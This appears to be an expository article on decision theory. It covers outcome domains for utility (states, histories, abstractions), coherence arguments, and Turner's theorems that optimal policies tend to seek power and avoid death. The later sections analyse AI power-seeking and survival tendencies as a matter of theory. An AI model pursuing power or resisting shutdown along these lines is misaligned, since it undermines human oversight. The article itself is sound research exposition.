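# High-level abstractions and utility over world histories in theories of rational agency

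## States, histories and abstractions as objects of preference

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. In the standard account, expected utility theory, the agent assigns a number (a utility) to each possible result of a choice, weights each number by the probability of that result, and takes the option with the highest total. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in the 1940s. Leonard Savage in 1954 and Richard Jeffrey in 1965 extended the approach to choices in which the agent isn't given the probabilities.

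Expected utility theory is a normative theory of agency because it concerns how an agent ought to choose, regardless of what people actually do. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, an essay on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), classifies decision theory as normative for this reason and distinguishes it from attempts to describe existing agents.

Anyone who applies the theory has to choose an outcome domain, the set of things to which utilities are assigned. Textbook examples use holidays or sums of money, while theorists who want to leave nothing out use complete states or histories of the universe. People care about friends, houses and debts, and few of them could say which arrangement of particles amounts to a friendship. The central theorem leaves open what the objects of preference should be and whether a theory of choice can work directly with the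 things people care about.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. *VNM Theorem*, by abramdemski, constructs these lotteries from "some set of outcomes". Each outcome counts as a lottery, and so does any assignment of probabilities to a finite number of lotteries. The agent compares lotteries two at a time, and four axioms constrain the comparisons. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson discuss all four in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

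Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easier to accept for two investment portfolios than for very different goods, such as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other requirements.

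Transitivity is the condition that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose someone accepts the first two comparisons but strictly prefers A to C. If they start with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back, so they end up with what they started with and less money.

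Under the continuity axiom, if an agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept some gamble that includes it, provided its chance is small enough. For example, many people who deny that they would risk their lives for ten dollars would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Under Independence, if B is at least as good as A, their ranking stays the same when the agent mixes each with the same chance of a third option. The agent's preference between two lotteries should depend only on how they differ.

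If an agent's preferences meet these four conditions, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ),

where pₖ is the probability that lottery L yields outcome Oₖ. The converse holds as well. The numbers come out of the preferences themselves. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and u(Bangkok) has to be 3/4. Setting the two ends at 1 and 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences, since the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

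The axioms constrain how preferences over lotteries relate to one another, but they don't define what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be a prize in dollars, the deaths of strangers or an entire history of the universe. A problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953 shows why this matters. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
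|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 is safe, and prefer L3 to L4 because they may win nothing either way. The last column is the same within each pair, so under Independence it should not affect the agent's preference. But without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4, so the two preferences contradict each other.

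They do so, however, only if "$0" names the same outcome in every lottery. Suppose this person finds winning nothing worse when they have turned down a certain $2,400. The $0 in L1 is then a different outcome from the $0 in L3, and Independence no longer connects the two choices. Steele and Stefánsson hold that an outcome's description must include any such difference that affects how desirable the outcome is. Whether a person violates the theory can thus depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Taken far enough, this reasoning supports the argument that utility over complete histories rules out nothing.

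### States, histories and coarser descriptions

A world state is a complete description of the world at one instant. A toy world with only two facts, whether it is raining and whether the window is open, has four possible states. A history, which many authors call a trajectory, is a complete sequence of world states from beginning to end. If the toy world lasts for two moments, it has 4 × 4 = 16 possible histories.

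Now suppose that somebody in this world has promised never to leave the window open in the rain. In one history, the window is shut in dry weather and stays shut when it starts to rain. In another, it rains while the window is open, and then somebody shuts the window while the rain continues. Both histories end in the same state, but the promise is kept only in the first. A utility function over histories can assign them different utilities, while one over final states must assign them the same utility.

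An abstraction is a description that treats many detailed states or histories as the same, or that adds a high-level variable to the detailed description. We can write an abstraction that merges states as a partition or, equivalently, as a map. A partition puts each state in exactly one group, such as "rain comes in" (raining, window open) or "the room stays dry" (the other three states). A map f takes each detailed state to its coarse description, and each group contains all the states with the same description. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and on that view each group is a proposition.

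The map f extends preferences over a few coarse descriptions to the whole detailed world. If v assigns a number to each coarse description, then v(f(s)) assigns one to every detailed state s. A reviewer of John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on what human values refer to, builds a model of this kind and also requires that changes in the detailed world, seen through the map, be changes that the coarse model allows. This requirement limits which coarse descriptions can be used. "The room stays dry" may be all that the occupant cares about, but it is a poor basis for prediction, because what happens when rain starts depends on whether the window is open.

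A refinement replaces a description with one that draws more distinctions. Suppose the toy world also contains a third fact, whether a rug lies under the window. Each old state splits in two, giving eight states, and the old description becomes a partition of the new one. The occupant, who used to treat "rain comes in" as simply bad, may find that it is bad only when the rug is there. In Steele and Stefánsson's everyday example, drinking lemonade at the weekend is better in hot weather than in cold, so "I drink lemonade this weekend" has to be split according to the weather, and split again if it matters which friend shares the drink. It is hard to say in advance where the splitting should stop, which is largely why theorists end up with complete worlds as outcomes.

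A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choices, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, usually probabilistically. Most versions attach a reward to each step and have the agent maximise the expected sum. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation or past history. If the occupant of the two-fact world can either move the window or leave it alone, there are 2⁴ = 16 policies that depend only on the present state. An occupant who should apologise only after breaking the promise needs a policy that also depends on the past, unless the state records the breach.

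### Causal and protocol abstractions

The promise and the temperature of a room are both high-level, but in different ways. Names for the difference come from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the question *How path dependent are human values*, which a user asked on 15 April 2022.

The questioner started from Wentworth's claim that human values depend on latent variables, which are variables in a person's world model that the person infers rather than observes directly, such as trees and friendships. The question concerned a narrower class, hidden variables that have no effect on anything observable. If the hidden variable hₖ at moment k depends only on the observable state xₖ, the present state determines it. If it also depends on hₖ₋₁, determining it requires the whole sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. The toy promise is of the second kind. It starts as "kept", becomes "broken" at any moment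 when it rains with the window open, and stays broken, without affecting how the rain or the window behaves afterwards.

The questioner's own example was personal identity. If someone copied a person perfectly and then removed the original, the resulting state of the world could be identical to one in which nothing had happened. People who knew the history might still disagree about whether the same person was there.

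The commenter tailcalled replied that many useful concepts instead group distinct things because they have similar causes and effects, which the commenter called causal abstraction. "Heat" adds up the motion of molecules whose separate directions make no difference (strictly, as a reply pointed out, this is internal energy). "Human" covers many genetic patterns that code for much the same thing. Such concepts will often need no history, though tailcalled allowed for exceptions. For example, a person has fairly steady effects over a lifetime, but if a destructive scan moved the mind to a computer and left the body behind, some of those effects would follow the mind and others would stay with the body.

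The questioner then raised the rightful ownership of a house, which tailcalled considered a different kind of thing, a protocol abstraction. People add a variable of this kind to their picture of the world and update it by agreed rules, whereas a temperature changes according to physical law. The suggested purpose was mainly social coordination, since the rules give people a fact to appeal to even when somebody lies. Debts are also protocol abstractions, and the two participants agreed that personal identity has elements of both kinds. The questioner added that this distinction does not quite match the one between variables that have a causal role and those that don't. A concept may group things by their effects and still have no causal role in a deeper theory, as is perhaps the case for atoms in quantum field theory.

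The commenter tailcalled then wrote that normative theories of agency usually ignore abstractions, and that protocol abstractions in particular had received little study. Utility functions over histories could technically handle them, since the whole history fixes the value of hₖ, but this solution seemed unnatural to tailcalled. Among other things, tailcalled suspected that such functions might favour power-seeking to an extraordinary degree, and hoped for a narrower class.

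These are forum comments a few paragraphs long, without formal definitions or proofs. Their complaint of neglect is also too broad. Jeffrey's theory, for example, assigns desirability to propositions, which can be as coarse as the agent likes. The complaint seems fairer for protocol abstractions.

### Five tests for a proposal

Wentworth's essay describes several features of human values that a satisfactory outcome domain would have to accommodate. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so they can hardly be evaluating complete physical descriptions. Yet they want other people to actually be happy, not just appear to be. They also don't need to consider everything they value when making a decision. If utility is a sum Σ f(Xᵢ) over many separate features of the world and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare the options by f(X₃) without computing the sum.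 Wentworth gives the example of a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness he values but whom his choices almost never affect in a way he can predict. Some things people value, such as the happiness of ghosts, may turn out not to exist.

These points, together with the silence of the VNM theorem, suggest five questions to put to any proposal about the objects of preference.

1. Does it rule out some behaviour? A theory that fits every possible course of action offers neither advice nor criticism. To pass, a proposal has to exclude at least some patterns of choice.

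2. Can it state the concerns people have? The utility function should be able to respond to a friendship or a broken promise, either directly or through a definition that the proposal supplies. If two situations differ in a way that matters to someone, the proposal should not force that person to value them equally.

3. Can an agent use it without evaluating whole worlds? Nobody can inspect a complete state of the universe, let alone a complete history. An agent should be able to compare its options by thinking about the things its choice is likely to affect.

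4. Do its verdicts survive refinement? When somebody adds a fact to the description, as with the rug, each old outcome splits into several new ones. If the recommended choice then changes although the agent does not care about the added fact, the earlier recommendation owed something to the description as well as to the agent's values.

5. Do its verdicts survive replacement of the agent's model? A refinement keeps the old distinctions, whereas a new theory of the world may discard them, as it does for someone who stops believing in ghosts. The proposal should then tell the agent what becomes of preferences that it had stated in the discarded terms.

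## Utility over complete histories and what it rules out

A utility function over complete histories can depend on anything that happens, including a broken promise that leaves no trace in the final state. This makes histories an attractive outcome domain. But in 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that any behaviour, however pointless, maximises some utility function over histories.

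Shah was responding to a line of thought about advanced AI in which theorems such as VNM seem to show that any sufficiently capable system will act as an expected utility maximiser, a kind of agent many people consider dangerous. Shah's argument applies to people as much as to machines, because it relies only on the freedom to choose the utility function.

### A utility function for every policy

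The construction starts from a policy, assumed for now to be deterministic, meaning that the same past always leads to the same action. Shah assigned a utility of 1 to each step at which the agent's action matches the policy and 0 to every other step. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and an agent that follows any other policy gets a lower total.

A stricter, all-or-nothing version scores each history as a whole and is easier to work through. Compare every action in a history with the action that the policy gives at that point. If all of them match, assign the history 1. If even one differs, assign it 0:

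U(H) = 1 if aₜ = π(hₜ) at every step t, and 0 otherwise,

where π is the policy, hₜ is the past up to step t, and aₜ is the agent's action at step t.

An agent that follows π produces a matching history whatever the world does, so it always gets utility 1. Since U never exceeds 1, π maximises expected utility. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that its actions match those of π at every step.

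In the toy world, suppose it is dry and the window is open. The occupant can move the window (shut it if open, open it if shut) or leave it alone. Then it rains with probability 0.3 or stays dry with probability 0.7, and the occupant chooses again. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete histories.

Now take an occupant with a perverse policy. They leave the window open at first, keep it open if it rains, and shut it if the weather stays dry. The all-or-nothing function assigns these utilities:

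| First action | Weather | Second action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Rain | Leave | 1 |
| Leave | Rain | Move | 0 |
| Leave | Dry | Leave | 0 |
| Leave | Dry | Move | 1 |
| Move | Either | Either | 0 |

The perverse policy has expected utility 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. Leaving the window alone at first and then moving it whatever the weather gets 0.7, and never touching it gets 0.3. The sensible policy of shutting the window only if it rains gets 0. Swapping the ones and zeros in the first four rows is enough to make the sensible policy optimal instead.

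Shah's step-by-step scoring can give a different answer if the agent can end the history early. If the policy's first action ends the history, an agent that follows the policy scores 1, while an agent that does something else first and then matches the policy for two steps scores 2. Shah assumed histories that never end, and held that either version works for those. For a policy that chooses at random, we change the all-or-nothing function slightly so that it assigns 1 to every history in which the policy might have chosen each action. The random policy still maximises expected utility, but many other policies now do too.

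The construction is even simpler for an observer who sees only what an agent actually did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the agent could have a utility function that rates the actual history above all others.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) illustrates the result with a creature that twitches on the ground. It may want to make exactly the right twitch in each situation and not care about the consequences. It may want the whole universe to unfold in a particular way that happens to include these twitches. Or it may be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case twitching is as good as anything else.

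Shah concluded that expected utility maximisation doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, by which he meant roughly behaviour that people would intuitively recognise as pursuing a goal. Even a critical reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, describes this argument as technically sound. The constructed utility function is also useless as advice, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what the agent will do.

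### The circular traveller

An obvious response is to assign utilities to states instead. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) compares utilities over states with utilities over histories. Ngo was examining a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that strong enough optimisation will remove any incoherence that people could have predicted, because incoherent agents act against their own interests. An agent is coherent in this sense if its preferences satisfy axioms such as VNM's.

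The VNM theorem concerns an agent's preferences at a single moment. These preferences are largely hypothetical, because the outcomes are mutually exclusive and the agent receives only one. Yudkowsky's claim is about agents' observable behavior over time, so Ngo had to extend the definition of coherence before he could assess the claim.

If the outcomes are states, every action is a choice between lotteries over states. The agent's behaviour is coherent if some fixed assignment of utilities to states makes each of its choices the best one available, taking later choices into account. The value of being in state s is then

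V(s) = u(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where u(s) is the utility of the state itself and the sum is the expected value of the states to which action a may lead. This is a Bellman equation, which breaks a long sequence of choices into single steps. If the outcomes are histories, every action is a choice between lotteries over entire sequences, and the agent's preferences about the future may depend on the past in any way at all.

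Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller could have stayed put in any of the three cities. Write F, J and B for the cities and c for what $50 is worth to the traveller. If utility attaches to states, the three legs require

V(J) − c ≥ V(F), V(B) − c ≥ V(J), V(F) − c ≥ V(B).

Adding these inequalities gives −3c ≥ 0, which is impossible if the traveller values money at all. The traveller is incoherent because one of the cities must be at least as good as the other two, and someone already there has no reason to pay to leave.

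The contradiction disappears when utility is defined over histories. The complete round trip is one outcome, staying at home with the $150 is another, and the traveller prefers the trip. Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly back, when the customer wanted to see Paris and come home.

Yudkowsky uses the circular trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky couldn't have had utility over histories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires outcomes to be states. Restricting them to states requires a separate argument, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

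### Aims that states cannot express

There are also good reasons not to restrict utility functions to world states. Suppose an author wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded. In year 800, there may be no record of whether anybody read the book in year 300, or somebody may have falsified the records. The author's aim concerns the whole sequence of states, so a utility function over individual states cannot express it.

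Shah suggested to Ngo another example, that of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. This musician would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who hold themselves to moral rules or virtues are also better described as caring about histories, and that almost everyone does so to some extent. Whether someone has broken a promise, for example, depends on how the situation came about, as in the toy world.

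One could object that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so a complete description of the present would fix the entire past, including who read the book in the year 300. Ngo sets this aside because he doesn't think expectations about behaviour should depend on such low-level physics. He adds that the objection wouldn't help someone defending utility functions over states anyway. If each state encodes its own past, a utility function over states can express any preference that one over histories can, and Shah's construction works for states too.

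The same thing happens on a smaller scale when somebody adds a record to the state. If the state of the toy world includes a marker for whether the promise is broken, utility over states can respond to the promise. With enough markers the state becomes a diary of everything that has happened. (A later section, on ownership and debts, covers the conditions under which utility over histories reduces to a sum of step-by-step rewards.)

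### States that never recur

Even without a diary, the case against the traveller depends on a simplification. By the time they are back in San Francisco they have aged by a few hours and formed new memories, and perhaps they are sunburned. The sun has moved as well. Strictly speaking they have arrived in a new state, F′. The last leg of the trip then requires only that V(F′) − c ≥ V(B), and the three inequalities add up to

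V(F′) ≥ V(F) + 3c.

If utility is defined over complete histories, the traveller can consistently value being in San Francisco after the trip at least $150 more than being there before it. Ngo observes that no fully detailed state ever recurs, so no series of choices can prove an agent incoherent.

Some of these small differences should count, such as differences in what an agent remembers. An agent may leave a good place to find out what is in a bad one and then come back, and the few bits of information it gains can be worth a lot. If the state did not include memories, the agent would seem to have gone in a circle for nothing, like the traveller.

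The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about details that people usually ignore, such as the pattern of static on a television. For example, if someone turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we conclude that their preferences are inconsistent. But accepting the second offer leads to a different state, in which they have an ice cream and also remember refusing one. Most people think this difference is too slight to justify the reversal, but the axioms don't require an agent to agree.

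Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, does the same by adding dates to outcomes. An agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and pays a penny each time. These trades need not violate transitivity, though they appear to. The agent may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences concern six different outcomes, so they don't form a cycle.

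The charge against the traveller therefore holds only if someone first decides which details count. John Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart, discussed in a later section, is one attempt to make that decision in a principled way. Ngo concluded that we would have to group outcomes by the features humans consider important, with an exception for aims that extend over time. He argued that the usual coherence arguments would then no longer apply, because they are mathematical and the grouping depends on human judgement. To predict behaviour, he preferred Shah's looser, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness to formal coherence. Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the essay's general argument.

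Utility over states is a weaker alternative than it first appears, because who counts as irrational depends on how finely states are described. If the description includes only which city someone is in and how much money they have, tourists count as irrational along with confused travellers, but if it is complete, nobody does.

### What the axioms still constrain

The VNM axioms still constrain preferences over lotteries when the outcomes are histories. Take one history in which the traveller makes the round trip, one in which they stay at home, and one in which they move to San Jose for good. Somebody who prefers the round trip to staying, staying to moving, and moving to the round trip violates transitivity, even though each option is a whole history.

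Or suppose the traveller ranks the round trip first, home second and San Jose last, and is indifferent between home for certain and an even chance of the other two. If the round trip has utility 1 and San Jose has utility 0, home has utility 1/2. The traveller must then prefer a 60 per cent chance of the round trip, with San Jose otherwise, to staying at home. Refusing that gamble would contradict the earlier indifference.

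An observer cannot test these preferences by watching the traveller, because any choice the traveller makes becomes part of the history in which they make it. If they choose the round trip over staying at home, their history includes that choice, and nobody can offer them the same history again next week against a different alternative. The axioms constrain what the traveller would choose among lotteries that mostly can't be offered, but not what the traveller actually does.

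This is less damaging for a normative theory than for a predictive one, because people who are deliberating can consult their own preferences and may find that they conflict. Grace builds her reply to Shah on this possibility. She argues that coherence constrains behaviour, preferences and beliefs jointly. An outsider can invent a utility function that fits someone's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the person is coherent, because their real preferences may differ from the invented ones.

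In one of her examples, an automated assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to an upgrade that adds morning classes for $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week without the morning classes that were the point of the upgrade. An observer can rationalise these choices by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or enjoys talking to the gym's sales program. But if the assistant only wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these two aims differently in different comparisons, then by its own standards it has given money away for nothing, which gives it a reason to change.

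Grace also describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off, so the difference inside the cars affects what happens later.

Shah's construction shows that coherence rules out no behaviour, but Grace concludes that it could still make some behaviour much less likely. If a creature treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, and wastes balls as a result, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a preference for one particular sequence of trades. An agent that reforms itself in this way will usually end up with preferences close to its original ones, but it will waste less and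 so reach its goals more effectively. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still choose incoherently in Allais's problem, after all, and a creature with nothing resembling preferences may be under no such pressure.

The weak point in this reply is the notion of a real preference. Grace admitted that it is unclear what inside a creature should count as one, and suggested that it may be whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this again defines preferences by behaviour, which makes them vulnerable to Shah's argument. The objection seems less serious for humans, who can at least report what they want, however unreliably. Shah accepted that an agent that already cares about things may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. He had meant to deny only that intelligence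 by itself implies caring about anything.

### The argument from exploitation

The pressure that Grace describes depends on incoherence leaving an agent worse off, and the usual evidence that it does is the money pump. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examines the argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility because otherwise others could exploit them, by which he means trade them into a guaranteed loss. He breaks the argument into three premises and rejects them all.

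One premise is that agents who violate any of the four VNM axioms are exploitable. For continuity, Bales finds no such argument in the literature. The nearest thing concerns an agent that regards some outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk, and also a 1 per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on without end. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, since the agent gets a real reduction in risk for its penny. (Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds, but others dispute it.)

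Another premise is that advanced systems will avoid being exploitable. Bales points to company boards, which face fierce competition but often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, even though each member's own preferences may be consistent. Evidently the danger of exploitation is small, or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

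An agent loses money to a money pump only if someone operates it, and fraud or force works just as well on agents who satisfy every axiom. Consistency is also computationally demanding, because computing expected utilities over finely described states is intractable. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push agents somewhat closer to expected utility maximisation, especially when someone is likely to exploit them.

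The remaining premise is that it would be useful to know that a system maximises expected utility. Here Bales agrees with Shah. The theory leaves both the utilities and the probabilities open, and either can be chosen to fit strange behaviour. An occupant who hates a wet floor but leaves the window open in the rain maximises expected utility if they are convinced the window is shut. So an informative theory has to limit the agent's beliefs as well as its utility function, for example by requiring its probabilities to roughly follow the evidence.

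Bales proposes considering only utility functions that the agent could plausibly have. One might argue, for instance, that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions, which would exclude a function that is just a long list of approved twitches. Another approach, which the next section examines, is to count how many utility functions would lead an agent to seek power. But the exploitation argument was supposed to yield predictions from almost no assumptions, and the repaired version requires substantial knowledge of the agent's goals. Bales raises the possibility that the predictions would then come mostly from this knowledge.

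### Grouping histories by what matters

In a comment on Ngo's essay, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment and decision theory, made the more specific suggestion of keeping histories but dividing them into groups and assigning utilities to the groups. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimisation process within reach of our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Optimisation processes here include anything that steers the world towards some results over others, such as a person, a company or natural selection.

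This blocks the all-or-nothing function for the twitching creature. Suppose it twitches according to a random sequence R. Nobody is likely to care whether it follows R or another random sequence R′, so any group that contains a history with R also contains one with R′. A utility function over the groups therefore can't give the top value to the R-histories alone. The proposal still allows for aims that can't be expressed in terms of states. For example, an author cares whether somebody read a book in every year, which is a property of histories.

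Suppose, in the window example, that it is raining and the occupant shuts the window if a neighbour's phone rings but leaves it open if the phone is silent. The ringing carries no information about anything else, and nobody cares about it. With complete histories as outcomes, the all-or-nothing function makes this policy uniquely optimal. With Dai's groups, shutting the window leads to "dry room" and leaving it open leads to "wet room", whether or not the phone rings. Shutting the window when the phone rings requires that a dry room be at least as good as a wet one, and leaving it open when the phone is silent requires the reverse, so only someone who is indifferent between the two could follow this policy.

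An observer who sees the occupant act only once learns much less. A preference for dry rooms explains a shut window after the phone rang, and a preference for wet rooms explains an open window when the phone was silent. Watching for several days helps only if the observer assumes that the occupant values each day separately and in the same way. Otherwise, the occupant may want a particular mixture of wet and dry days. The grouping restores constraints on whole policies, but any single observed history can still be optimal because we can always give the highest utility to the group that contains it.

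The groups of histories may also turn out to be very fine-grained. Tourists care about round trips, so the circular traveller remains coherent. If somebody built a machine that cared about television static, histories that differed only in their static would need separate groups.

Ngo replied that the proposal rests on empirical facts about which goals agents are likely to have, and that coherence arguments add little once we argue from such facts. Dai answered that the proposal still gives Yudkowsky's claim a reasonable interpretation that avoids Shah's criticism.

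## How the domain of utility changes results on power-seeking

Even if every behaviour maximises some utility function, some behaviours may be optimal for far more utility functions than others. Bales mentioned counting these functions as a way to get predictions from expected utility theory, and the AI researcher Alex Turner had already worked out a method. His results matter for the choice of outcome domain because the count can change enormously when we assign utilities to a different kind of outcome, even though the agent and its world stay the same.

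### Counting permuted utility functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah et al., 2021) proved the original theorems for Markov decision processes. In the paper, a state's power is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions. An agent that can reach more states tends to have more power, so dying tends to reduce its power by leaving it unable to reach other states.

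Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), explain the method with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. If the player's utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, the player goes left. There are six ways to permute these utilities among the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so two thirds of the permutations favour going right.

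The general proof starts with any version that favours death. Exchanging the values of death and the cherry gives a version that favours the cherry, and exchanging those of death and the apple gives one that favours the apple. These new versions are all different, so at least two versions favour survival for each one that favours death.

More generally, suppose we can copy the smaller option's outcomes into the larger option's in n ways, by relabelling them so that the copies don't overlap. Then, for any starting utility function, at least n/(n + 1) of its versions favour the larger option or rank the two equally. The result also holds for agents that aren't perfect maximisers, as long as changing their parameters redirects their choices the way swapping utilities does here. It doesn't cover an agent that always takes the same action whatever its parameters.

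*Montezuma's Revenge*, another game Turner and Tadepalli discuss, shows that it matters what utility attaches to. The player starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action except down is fatal. If utility attaches to the first action itself, at least four fifths of the versions of the utility function favour a fatal action. If it attaches to the states the player can reach later, most versions favour going down, because a dead player can reach few states.

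A similar effect occurs in computer chess. An engine that assigns a random value to every position still plays better the further ahead it searches. It tends to reach positions where it has more legal moves, because a branch with more final positions is more likely to contain the highest random value. It does not have this tendency when it searches only one move ahead.

### One agent and three domains

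Turner later extended the method to utility functions that need not be sums of rewards. In his example, an agent watches a 2×2 black-and-white image for ten steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that it can keep choosing pixels but its choices no longer change the image. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control until the end.

Suppose utility attaches to histories of actions and observations, as in Shah's construction. After flipping pixel 1 or pixel 2, the agent chooses among four pixels nine more times, so each first move leads to 4⁹ = 262,144 complete histories. A dead agent's choices have no effect, but they are still part of its history. We can therefore pair each history that starts with pixel 1 with one that starts with pixel 2 and swap their utilities. This turns every utility function that favours pixel 2 into one that favours pixel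 1, and vice versa, so exactly as many versions favour death as favour survival. Optimal behaviour for a utility function picked at random from this domain would look like random twitching.

If utility depends only on the observations, here the sequence of images, all the histories that begin with death merge into one outcome because they look the same. The surviving histories remain distinct because each image shows which pixel the agent has just flipped. This leaves 262,144 outcomes with survival and one with death, so at least 262,144/262,145 of the versions weakly favour survival.

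The exponent is 9 because the agent acts before each observation, so ten flips produce ten images and only the first flip is settled in advance. If the last flip took effect only after the final image, the exponent would be 8 and there would be 65,536 surviving histories. Turner's own example, with a 100×100 image and fifty steps, has 10¹⁹⁶ surviving histories.

The rule also applies when the agent survives but has fewer options. Suppose the first action confines it to two of the four pixels. It can then produce 2⁹ = 512 image sequences, and 512 separate copies of that set fit into the 262,144 available to an unrestricted agent. At least 512/513 of the versions therefore favour keeping all four pixels.

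For the third domain, Turner turned the example into a Markov decision process. A state consists of the image, the time and whether the agent is alive, and the utility of a history is a discounted sum of rewards,

U = Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ),

where R(sₜ) is the reward for the state at step t and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. After the last flip the agent stays in its final state forever. If it discounts very little, or simply maximises its average reward per step, only that final state matters.

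Turner counted 2⁴ = 16 possible final images for a surviving agent, which would give a share of 16/17. But the agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step. After ten flips, an even number of pixels must differ from the starting image: none, two or all four. This leaves 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 images, and the agent can reach all of them after flipping pixel 2 first. The correct share is therefore 8/9. (Any other fixed number of steps from four up also gives eight images. The full sixteen would require an option to leave the image alone.)

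If the utility function is coarser still and depends only on whether the agent is alive, the tendency disappears again. The table gives the exact shares for utility functions without ties.

| Domain | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 262,144 | 262,144/262,145 |
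| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Alive or dead | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row merges some outcomes from the row above. Merging the histories of dead agents creates the tendency to survive, and merging those of living agents weakens it, so the effect of a coarser domain depends on which histories it merges. None of the four domains rules out flipping pixel 1, since in each of them some utility function gives the top value to an outcome in which the agent is dead.

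The first two domains also fail one of Wentworth's requirements, because observations may not distinguish a happy friend from one who only looks happy.

Merged outcomes can become distinct again if the environment records the agent's actions. If each image came with a note of the agent's last action, the observations alone would contain as much information as the actions and observations together, and the tendency to stay alive would vanish. A commenter objected to Turner that this seemed absurd, because it meant that the tendency could be removed from any environment by adding a log that records the agent's actions, much as a security camera does, and affects nothing else.

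Turner replied that a camera gets no new information from an agent that has been blown up, whereas the log supernaturally keeps recording the agent's choices. He added that utility functions that ignore the log favour survival as much as before, and that the tendency disappears only if we also count all the functions that depend on the log. The commenter answered that a deterministic, reversible world may already contain such a log, because everything the agent has done can be worked out from the world's complete state. Ngo set aside this same feature of physics when he compared states with histories.

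Adding the log is a refinement that changes the count across all possible agents, but not the best action for any single agent that doesn't care about the log. A share such as 8/9 therefore depends partly on how we describe the world.

### Utility that depends on a few features

A person usually cares about a few features of a state, as does a designer who scores a program by the points it earns in a game. It is hard to imagine anyone assigning a separate utility to each of a trillion states. Turner examined what happens to the counts when utility depends only on a few features.

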